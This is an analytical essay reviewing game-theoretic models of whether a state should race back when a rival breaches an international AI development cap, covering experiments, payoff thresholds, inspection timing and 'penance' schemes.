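In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step along the track, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each round. The player further along at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

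A player who chose Unsafe risked a setback at the end that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only a player who had won or tied could suffer it. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

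Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent, and a player's general taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their choices in the game. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its players seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

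They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In their simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. A different regression, of a type they had planned beforehand, showed a weaker effect that just missed statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were roughly a third higher for each step they were behind (*p* = 0.048). In a similar regression that left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn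 that none of these patterns shows that one round's choice caused the next.

They also simulated a population of players who each used one of four fixed strategies. One always played Safe and another always played Unsafe. The other two copied the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the only stable outcome was for everyone to start with Safe and then copy. This is mildly encouraging for a treaty that relies on matching, because copying punishes a cheat and rewards a return to safety. At 10 and 60 per cent, the stable strategies began with Unsafe.

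The risk to their own winnings often didn't stop players in the experiment from answering Unsafe with Unsafe. But they were playing for small sums, and one player's setback never affected the other. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model by Han and others, also put the risk only on the player who cut corners. Two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would hold back if matching put both sides in danger, as it would for a responder.

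### Stolen models, lost inspections and war

If the responder builds a more capable model, the breacher may steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that only a developer at the fifth can hold off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They use this to argue that the winner of a race may not keep its lead for long. Such weak security also means that a responder that races could speed up the breacher's progress. A responder that stayed under its cap would have less worth stealing. The danger is smaller if the breacher already has much better models of its own, because it would gain little from the theft.

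Security measures also have a drawback. According to Rendall and colleagues, racing states would keep more secrets, making it harder for the public to debate the dangers and for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

Matching could also end whatever oversight the treaty had set up. Inspectors who check the size of training runs might notice other dangers, and each government might tell the other about accidents. If the responder drops the whole agreement, both states lose these benefits. But it could exceed the cap and still let inspectors in and report accidents, provided the breacher did the same. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each side had an interest in the other's weapons being safe.

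Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests, oddly, that a race could be safer when the teams know less. For two teams with *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows anything about capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows its own capability, and about 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. However, the model leaves out the main purpose of inspections, which is to find dangerous work and get somebody to stop it.

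A mutual race could end in war before either side lost control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues think it would push both militaries to automate more decisions and leave each unsure of the other's strength. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead, the other might attack its data centres. They doubt such an attack is likely now, because governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would be reluctant to attack a nuclear power over it. Some of this danger remains if only the breacher races, since the other state, having chosen not to race, may see an attack as its only way to stop the breacher.

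### If the breacher would race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the main objection to their case, which is that if a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever a state does, so joining the race adds only a little danger and makes the rival much less likely to dominate. They decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. They answer that no opponent is certain to race, and that a state which holds back makes its opponent less likely to do so.

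They made that argument about a race they thought had not begun. After a breach, the other side has already started, so the responder can only hope to get it to stop, and the breacher has just shown how much it values continuing.

The numbers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate their argument actually favour matching a rival that is determined to race. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state facing a determined racer would therefore get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only the order of these numbers matters, and that even the order might be wrong, because human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. A responding state that shared this worry might rank a mutual race last.

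Two formal models also suggest that holding back alone achieves little. In Gan's model, when one company slowed to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slowed only part of the way, so the risk fell much less than it would have under a rule that bound everyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyzes restraint between countries, concludes that a country can even raise the risk for the world by limiting its own industry.

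But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could cause a catastrophe at many stages, including long after the first AGI, for example if a later system turned out to be misaligned or fell into the wrong hands. If so, a breacher that completes one oversized run without disaster could still cause one later, and a responder that joins in may add to the danger for years. The longer the breacher might take to cause a catastrophe, the more there is to gain from persuading it to stop.

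### If the more careful developer finishes first

A responder might even reduce the danger by racing, if its developers are more careful than the breacher's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in a June 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss. He wanted the United States to get well ahead of China because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of the lead to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

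Suppose the breacher has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races alone. If the responder races too, both hurry, and the breacher's chance rises to 24 per cent. The responder is more careful and has a 14 per cent chance. Each is equally likely to finish first. If only the first system finished can cause a catastrophe, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is the average of the two, 19 per cent, slightly below the original 20. But if both systems get built and either can independently cause a catastrophe, the risk is about 35 per cent, 15 points higher than with the breacher alone.

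So the argument works only if the winner stops the loser, or at least makes the loser's system safe. Aschenbrenner proposed that Washington oversee a safety regime once it had the lead. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and would then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more damage than Americans could bear. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, since it has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

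A gentler way to make the loser's system safe would be to share alignment methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learned how to align one would have good reason to publish the solution. The state responding to the breach could do this without racing if it could find the solution using models below the cap.

Better safety methods may also lead a state to go faster. In Gan's model, companies responded to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remained, so this weakens the case for a careful responder but does not refute it.

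Timing is a harder problem. Aschenbrenner was writing about a country that he thought could stay ahead, but a state that kept the agreement starts behind, unless it had a large advantage before the breach. It has to catch up before it has any lead to use for safety work, and until then it has the same reasons to cut corners as any other team that is losing.

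## When standing still beats racing back in one-shot models

A responder whose rival has raced ahead might add to the risk of catastrophe by racing back, but might lose to the breacher by keeping to its cap. Several researchers have compared these dangers in one-shot models, in which each state chooses once between racing and holding (keeping to its limits). In most of these models, the responder should match a breach however terrible a catastrophe would be. Holding is better only if defeat is less bad than catastrophe and two racing states are more dangerous than one.

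### An agreement that depends on retaliation

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how the owner was using them. In an appendix, they ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement that the powers could verify using such chips.

They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. Three other quantities matter. U(W) is the value of winning the race safely, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the state that breaches first goes on to win. The agreement is stable if a breach is worth less than keeping it:

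U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35. The agreement then holds unless the first state to breach has at least a 0.74 chance of winning, or odds of about three to one.

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They reason that a state that valued resources in proportion to their size might value victory at between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would value it near 1. Their 10 per cent is a rough adjustment of a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because they expect the risk to be higher in an uncoordinated race and also count lesser disasters, such as a war between great powers.

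The result is sensitive to U(W). If U(W) is 2, a breacher needs only a 0.56 chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie write that the agreement is stable whatever the breacher's chances of winning if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, that threshold is 33 per cent rather than 67.

All these figures assume the responder matches the breach as soon as it finds out. If the responder held instead, the breacher would be almost certain to win unless a catastrophe occurred. A breach would then be worth close to 1.35, and the agreement would fail.

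In the model, the responder always matches. When the breacher's chance of winning is 0.74, matching is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.35. Holding is worth 0, because Aarne and Petrie give defeat the same value as extinction. Even if a race carried a 99 per cent risk of catastrophe, the responder would prefer its tiny chance of winning. The threat to match is credible only because of how the model values defeat.

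### Putting a value on defeat

Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". They add that correcting it could make a breach more tempting, because a breacher that lost the race would still have something left. They do not apply the correction to the responder, though it can reverse the responder's choice.

Let *L* be the value of defeat, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and the agreement is 1. (In the first section, *L* stood for the harm done by a reply.) If *L* is 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the agreement holds only if the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.57, rather than 0.74.

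A positive *L* is not enough to make the responder hold. If the risk of catastrophe were the same whether one state raced or two, matching would give the responder a chance of victory at no extra danger. So the model also needs separate risks for a lone race and a mutual race. Suppose they are 25 and 50 per cent (both invented), and suppose a responder that holds always loses to a breacher that avoids catastrophe. The responder's options are then worth the following:

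- Holding is worth 0.75 × *L*.
- Matching is worth 0.5 × (0.26 × 1.5 + 0.74 × *L*), which is 0.195 + 0.37*L*.

Holding is better when *L* is above 0.195/0.38, or about 0.51. So a government should keep its cap if it thinks life under the rival's dominance would be worth slightly more than half as much as the present order.

But the breacher can make the same calculation. With *L* at 0.6, holding is worth 0.45 to the responder and matching is worth 0.42, so the responder holds. The breacher then gets 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, more than the 1 it got from the agreement. If the responder matched, the breacher would get only 0.63. A threat to match would prevent the breach if the breacher believed it, but the responder would do better not to carry it out.

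This reversal happens only if the added risk is fairly large. If a lone race still carried a 25 per cent risk and a mutual race 30 per cent, matching would be better for every *L* up to 1. The risk of a mutual race would have to be at least 34 per cent before holding could be the better choice, and even then only for a responder that hardly minded losing.

People disagree widely about *L*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) comes from researchers in Britain and the United States who spent years running an exercise in which players act out an AI race. They grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and they thought that losing with autonomy and values intact would be far better than a global catastrophe. That puts *L* above zero, but doesn't show that it is above 0.51. A responder also can't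 be sure that a state that has just broken one agreement would keep another protecting the responder's autonomy.

### Models in which matching always pays

Other one-shot models leave out the risk a responder adds by racing, so they can't show a responder doing better by holding back. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both bear the full cost of the extra danger, so that cost doesn't rise if the other accelerates too.

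Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 4, and a careful country has a 30 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one. Against a rival that has already accelerated, staying careful is worth 5.8 and accelerating is worth 7, before subtracting the loss from the danger. That loss is the same either way, since one accelerating country is enough to cause all of it. Accelerating in response therefore gains 1.2, however large the danger is.

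The size of the danger affects whether anyone wants to accelerate in the first place. With these numbers, two careful countries can both stay careful if the expected loss is above 1.2. Abraham and colleagues say the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely. In this example, the responder should hold if accelerating would raise the expected loss by more than 1.2.

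*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has the same feature. It argues that a pause is easier to sustain than people think. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, neither side gains by breaking a pause once building carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. But the post assumes that this chance is the same whether one side builds or both do. On that assumption, a state whose rival is already building does better to build too, unless catastrophe is certain.

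*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the timing of deployment in a race that has already begun. Tan finds that the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision because it appears in the payoffs of both winner and loser. A worse catastrophe therefore gives no player a reason to wait, and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race either.

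Tan's argument assumes that the player that comes second gets a payoff of roughly zero and faces the same chance of ruin whatever it does. A responder that accepted both assumptions would have no reason to stand still, but the second assumption leaves out the danger from the responder's own laboratories.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the winner's prize. Sharing raises *L* and lowers U(W), so the responder has less to gain by matching. It also makes a breach less attractive to a state that expects to win more often than it loses. Improving the loser's outcome alone would not have this second effect.

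Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing risks war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, which game theorists usually define as one where each side would rather hold if the other holds, but would rather race if the other races. That is a good reason not to start a race, but it does not show that a state should stand still after its rival has started one.

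### Two thresholds for the cost of losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which not racing can be the better choice when a rival races. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. The model has five variables:

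- Δ is the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard. It is 0 when they are level.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured in safe wins. Both states get −*C* if it happens, and *C* can be greater than 1.
- *σ* is uncertainty. When it is low, a small lead nearly decides the race.
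- *s* is the level of safety. A paused state has *s* = 1 and never causes a catastrophe. A racing state has *s* = 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Pausing here means putting safety first, so a paused state can still win. If two states are level and both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. A state that pauses therefore gives up less than in the extended version of Aarne and Petrie's model, where the responder always lost.

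A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e* raised to the power (1 − *s*)/*σ*. With *σ* at 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, and even odds become about 4.5 to 1. The racer then wins 82 per cent of the time and the paused state 18 per cent.

A level state that races while its rival stays paused raises its chance of a safe win from 50 per cent to 69.5 per cent (85 per cent of 82), a gain of 19.5 points. It also creates a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe (15 per cent of 82). If *W* is 1, breaking the pause is worthwhile only if *C* is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6 (the breach threshold).

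If a state's rival is already racing, matching it raises the state's chance of a safe win from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent (85 per cent of 50), a gain of 24.3 points. It also raises the chance of catastrophe from 12.3 to 15 per cent, an increase of 2.7 points. Matching is worthwhile unless *C* is above about 8.9, which can be called the holding threshold.

Roussel and colleagues give general formulas for both:

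- The breach threshold is *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *q* − 1.
- The holding threshold is *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *q* is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, which is 0.5 when they are level. If *σ* is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins. A paused state then still wins 32 per cent of the time against a racing one. If *σ* stays at 0.1 but *W* is lowered to 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing is less bad for the state.

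Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so *σ* is better understood as how much luck affects who wins.

They sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both would keep a mutual pause, but each would race if it expected the other to. In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. With *σ* at 0.1 and *W* at 1, evenly matched states are in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9.

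### Why equal rivals have little to fear from a weak threat

The table gives the payoffs for two evenly matched states when *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

| *C* | Each state, if both pause | Breacher, if the responder holds | Responder, if it holds | Each state, if the responder matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
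| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state gains by breaching if nobody responds. But the responder does much better by matching the breach, which leaves the breacher with 0.28 instead of 0.50. A state that expected this would keep the pause. Roussel and colleagues still class this case as Preemption because the states in their game choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other. A threat to match works only if the responder can detect a breach in time to answer it.

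When *C* is 3, a breach would leave the breacher worse off even if the responder did nothing. Matching is still rational once a breach has happened, and it lowers the breacher's payoff from 0.33 to −0.03. The threat of matching therefore gives some protection against a rival that has overestimated its chances. It also makes false alarms dangerous. If a state wrongly concluded that its rival was racing, it would start to race, the rival would have good reason to follow, and both states' payoffs would drop from 0.50 to −0.03.

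When *C* is 10, matching a breach leaves the responder worse off than doing nothing. A would-be breacher can work that out but can't gain from it, because even an unanswered breach would lower its own payoff from 0.50 to −0.53.

So between level states that fear a loss of control equally, the temptation to breach disappears when *C* reaches 1.6, but the threat to match a breach stays credible until *C* reaches 8.9. The threat is therefore credible wherever the pause depends on it, and matching would harm the responder only at values of *C* where the rival is no longer tempted to breach.

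### When the rivals differ

This result can fail if one state is well ahead. Suppose the gap Δ is 0.2, with *σ* still at 0.1, so that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The laggard's breach threshold is then about 3.6, and the leader's holding threshold is about 1.4. If *C* is between these figures, the states are in the Subversion world, where the laggard gains by breaching and the leader would rather not match.

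With *C* at 2, for example, the laggard gets 0.12 by keeping the pause. If it breaches, it gets 0.21 if the leader holds and −0.20 if the leader matches, so a believable threat to match would deter it. But after a breach the leader gets 0.51 by holding and only 0.45 by matching, so the laggard can breach without expecting the leader to match.

The leader holds back because its own system would probably finish first. If it pauses, it still wins 62 per cent of the time, and a catastrophe can happen only in the other 38 per cent. If it races, it wins 88 per cent of the time, but every outcome carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing therefore raises the chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points for the leader, compared with fewer than 3 for a state level with its rival.

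The laggard, by contrast, would match a breach by the leader unless *C* was above about 16, because it has little chance of winning if it holds. Its threat to race back is therefore more believable than the leader's. But it doesn't need that threat at this gap, because the leader has no reason to breach, even if a catastrophe does no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

This happens only when the lead is substantial. With *σ* at 0.1, the leader would have to win more than about 79 per cent of races in which both states made the same choice for there to be a value of *C* at which the laggard would breach and the leader would hold. With *σ* at 0.2, the figure is about 64 per cent. States that are close together are safer in this respect, but a small lead does less to discourage the leader from breaching.

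Different beliefs can cause the same problem even when there is no gap between the states. Suppose two level states disagree about how bad a loss of control would be. The breacher puts *C* at 1 and the responder puts it at 12. The breacher expects to gain from an unanswered breach, and the responder will not match it because its estimate of *C* is above its holding threshold. If the breacher knows the responder's estimate, it has a strong incentive to breach.

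Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a single objective number and leave differing beliefs to later work. They also argue that the perceived cost is rising and that this makes a stable pause more likely, citing open letters, polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. Rising concern helps if both governments share it, but if only one becomes more worried, it may stop being willing to match a breach while the other is still tempted to commit one. The polls they cite are mostly of Americans, so they show little about how opinion is changing in China.

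To win support for a treaty, a worried government may say publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A less worried rival may then conclude that the government would not match a breach.

### How much depends on a small added risk

Level states should match over a wide range mainly because matching adds little to the danger. With *σ* at 0.1, matching raises the chance of catastrophe only from about 12 to 15 per cent, while it raises the responder's chance of finishing first from 18 to 50 per cent. A loss of control has to be very bad before 3 extra points of risk outweigh a 32-point gain in the chance of winning.

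The added risk is this small because Roussel and colleagues assume, as Armstrong and colleagues do, that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. One of the two systems will be built first, and if the breacher is racing, that system is probably unsafe already. Roussel and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and note that a state that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence.

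Suppose it does, and that either racing state's system has an independent 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out any gains. If the responder holds, the risk is 15 per cent, because the breacher finishes its system sooner or later. If the responder matches, the risk is nearly 28 per cent. Matching therefore adds about 13 percentage points of risk and raises the chance of a safe win by about 21 points, from 15.5 to 36 per cent. The holding threshold falls from 8.9 to about 1.6, while the breach threshold falls only from 1.6 to about 1.3.

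The temptation to breach still disappears slightly before the threat to match does, so a small disagreement about *C* is now enough to make the threat fail. If the breacher put *C* at 1.2 and the responder put it at 1.7, the breacher would gain by racing and the responder would hold. In a related comment under *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the LessWrong author says that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, both sides might prefer to pause once the risk was high enough, whatever the other did.

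The size of the added risk also explains why the two main models have such different thresholds for holding. On Aarne and Petrie's scale, where catastrophe is 0 and the agreement is 1, defeat had to be worth about 0.51 when matching added 25 points of risk. Roussel and colleagues' threshold of 8.9 converts to about 0.95 on the same scale, because defeat is then 8.9 units above catastrophe and the mutual pause is 9.4 units above it. With less than 3 points of added risk, a responder should hold only if losing the race would be a minor disappointment compared with a catastrophe.

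In this model, making racing more dangerous does not necessarily make holding more attractive, because the same variable, *s*, sets both the risk of racing and how much faster it makes a state. If a racing state's risk rises from 15 to 30 per cent, its speed advantage over a paused rival also doubles, and the paused state's chance of winning drops to about 5 per cent. The holding threshold then rises from 8.9 to about 21. In reality some reckless shortcuts might save very little time, so this result reflects how the model links risk to speed more than what a responder should do.

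*Agreements Have a Clock* puts the added risk much higher. In its simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race at full speed and 29 per cent when one of them pauses alone for a year. However, the country that pauses is the leader, and a year is the longest it can wait before the follower overtakes it. It gives up its lead but stays in the race, which is an easier choice than the one facing a responder that has fallen behind. The 29 per cent figure also depends on the danger ending once the first country's system arrives safely. If each country's system can cause a catastrophe separately, the risk is still 79 per cent even after both countries have paused for two years.

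Matching might also add no risk, up to a point. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of what safety research can handle. A company that is behind can therefore catch up without adding danger, unless it overtakes the leader or makes the leader speed up. In their "pacing equilibrium", the follower races until it draws level while the leader waits, and both then slow down if they are not too far ahead of safety.

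If that picture of the danger is right, a responder could match one oversized training run with another of the same size and then return to its cap, at little risk to itself. That picture is wrong if accidents depend on how many laboratories work at the frontier and how carefully each one works. In that case, a second laboratory could lose control of a model no more capable than one the breacher had run safely for months.

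## When a threat to restart AI development is believable

The one-shot models involve a single choice, but a real pause would last for years. A state that kept to it would have to notice a breach, decide whether to restart its own programme, and get that programme running before the breacher was too far ahead to catch. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper, the economist Li Gan examines when a state in that position would restart. In Gan's main example it would. But if racing back is dangerous enough, the threat to restart is not believable, and even perfect inspections would not deter a breach.

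### How long the responder has

Gan wanted a test for proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 36 months and one country is six months behind the other. Both freeze their capabilities but continue safety research.

If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, twice its original lag. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from adopting methods the leader has already developed, and that source runs out as the gap closes. A leader that restarts within those 12 months, the response window, still has some of its lead.

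The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because they go on installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it to begin with. After a year of the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would find it in time if it started when the pause did, but not if it started a year later.

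The closer the rivals are, the less time the responder has to act. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. If the two were level, any secret progress would put the breacher ahead at once, and the responder's time to act would depend on how large a lead had to be before it was decisive.

Being overtaken may also matter less than Gan's game implies. In the underlying simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower races falls behind. It then restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Being overtaken hurts the leader only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the breacher could use it for coercion. A leader that expected to win anyway would have less reason to restart early.

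### What restarting is worth

Each state in Gan's game values survival at 1 (*Y*) and full strategic control at another 4 (*Z*). The states split control evenly if both pause or both race, and a lone racer takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys everything of value. Its probability is 10 per cent if neither state races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

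The payoffs follow from these numbers:

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- A lone racer gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A state that waits while its rival races gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

A responder that catches the breach in time gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. In general, it restarts if

(1 − *p*₂) × *Z*/2 > (*c* − *d*) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *Y*

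where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of catastrophe with one and two racers, *c* is the cost of racing and *d* the cost of pausing. The left side is the control the responder recovers, multiplied by the chance that it survives to enjoy it. The right side is the extra cost of racing plus the extra danger to everything other than control. In the example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side 0.8.

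Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*, so the result should be checked against other values. With everything else fixed, the threat stops being believable once the risk of a mutual race passes about 53 per cent. It also stops being believable if defeat is not bad enough. In this example, a shared future is worth 3 and life under the rival is worth 1. If life under the rival were worth 1.5, half as much as a shared future, the responder would be indifferent between restarting and waiting. The extended version of Aarne and Petrie's model gave almost the same threshold.

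In Gan's model, the second racer adds 20 percentage points of risk, compared with fewer than 3 in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If racing back raised the risk only from 20 to 23 per cent, restarting would be worth 1.5 to the responder instead of 1.0. Gan's responder is willing to restart despite the large added risk, mainly because it would lose all its strategic control by waiting, and that control is two-thirds of what it has at stake.

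Two independent programmes that each carried a 20 per cent risk would together carry 36 per cent, so Gan's 40 per cent is only slightly worse. With these payoffs, the threat to restart fails only if the combined risk reaches 53 per cent. For that to happen, competition would have to make both states much more reckless, raising each programme's own risk from 20 to about 32 per cent. The margin is thinner when a lone race is more dangerous. A state is no longer tempted to breach alone once the risk of doing so reaches 34 per cent. Two independent programmes at that level would together carry 56 per cent, and the threat would fail at 58 per cent.

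### Why catching the breacher is not enough

If the responder will restart, a breacher caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying gets it 2.5, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. At those odds, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. If the responder won't restart, the breacher gets 3.2 whether or not anyone catches it.

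Inspections cost money, and inspectors have to find cheating faster as the window shrinks. In the main example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries, and Gan concludes that they would stop paying for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries never sign. Matched and verified safety research extends the agreement to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

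Delay in restarting also matters. If the responder needed two months to restart its laboratories, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Kennedy's advisers worried that scientists kept on standby for nuclear tests would move to other work, and an AI laboratory waiting for a breach could lose people too.

All these dates depend on the game's mild risks. At the 80 per cent risk that a mutual race carries in Gan's simulations, the leader would rather wait than restart, even if the second racer added no danger. A one-in-five chance of recovering control worth 2 is worth only 0.4, which is less than the extra 0.6 that racing would take off the leader's payoff. A high total risk, like a high added risk, can therefore make the threat unbelievable.

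Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. During the first six months it would need another kind of enforcement.

When Gan sets the danger much lower, so that a mutual race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable immediately, but the pause prevents less harm, so the countries will pay less to monitor it. The agreement lasts about three days at the main example's price for monitoring, and 5.3 months at half that price.

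### Letting the responder catch up alone

Barrett's penance for pollution treaties could be adapted to AI. The state that broke the agreement would stop racing, and only the responding state would exceed the cap. Gan's game doesn't allow this, because a state that starts racing cannot stop and nobody can renegotiate. But the game's payoffs can still be used to compare penance with the other responses.

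| After the responder catches the breach | Risk of catastrophe | Breacher gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breacher races on, responder waits | 20% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full penance: responder races alone to the end | 20% | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Limited penance: breacher keeps a fifth of control | 20% | 1.24 | 2.56 |
| Forgiveness: both pause again | 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

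Compared with a mutual race, full penance halves the risk and punishes the breacher more. But the breacher would refuse, because it gets 1.0 by racing on and only 0.6 by stopping.

Under a limited penance, the responder would advance alone until it had an agreed lead, and then both would pause again. If the breacher ended up with a fifth of strategic control, its payoff would be 1.24, which is better than it would get from a mutual race. The responder's payoff would be 2.56, slightly more than it would get by forgiving the breach, so it would have no reason to call off the punishment. The penance works if the breacher's share is between about 12.5 and 22 per cent. The breacher prefers to race if its share is smaller, while a larger share makes the responder prefer to forgive, which a state thinking of cheating can foresee. The range would be wider if forgiveness left the breacher with a head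 start, because the responder would then gain more from insisting on penance.

A limited penance deters a little less than a race would, so the chance of catching a breach would have to be about 36 per cent, rather than 32, to deter one. That seems a small drawback given that a limited penance would halve the danger.

The remaining 20 per cent comes from the responder's own laboratories. In these figures, the responder adds no risk compared with waiting while the breacher races, but it moves the risk onto its own soil. The figures also depend on the breacher's programme becoming harmless when it stops. In Gan's simulation, half the danger of an unrestricted race comes from using powerful systems and half from training the next ones. The breacher would therefore have to shut down its new model as well as halt its training runs.

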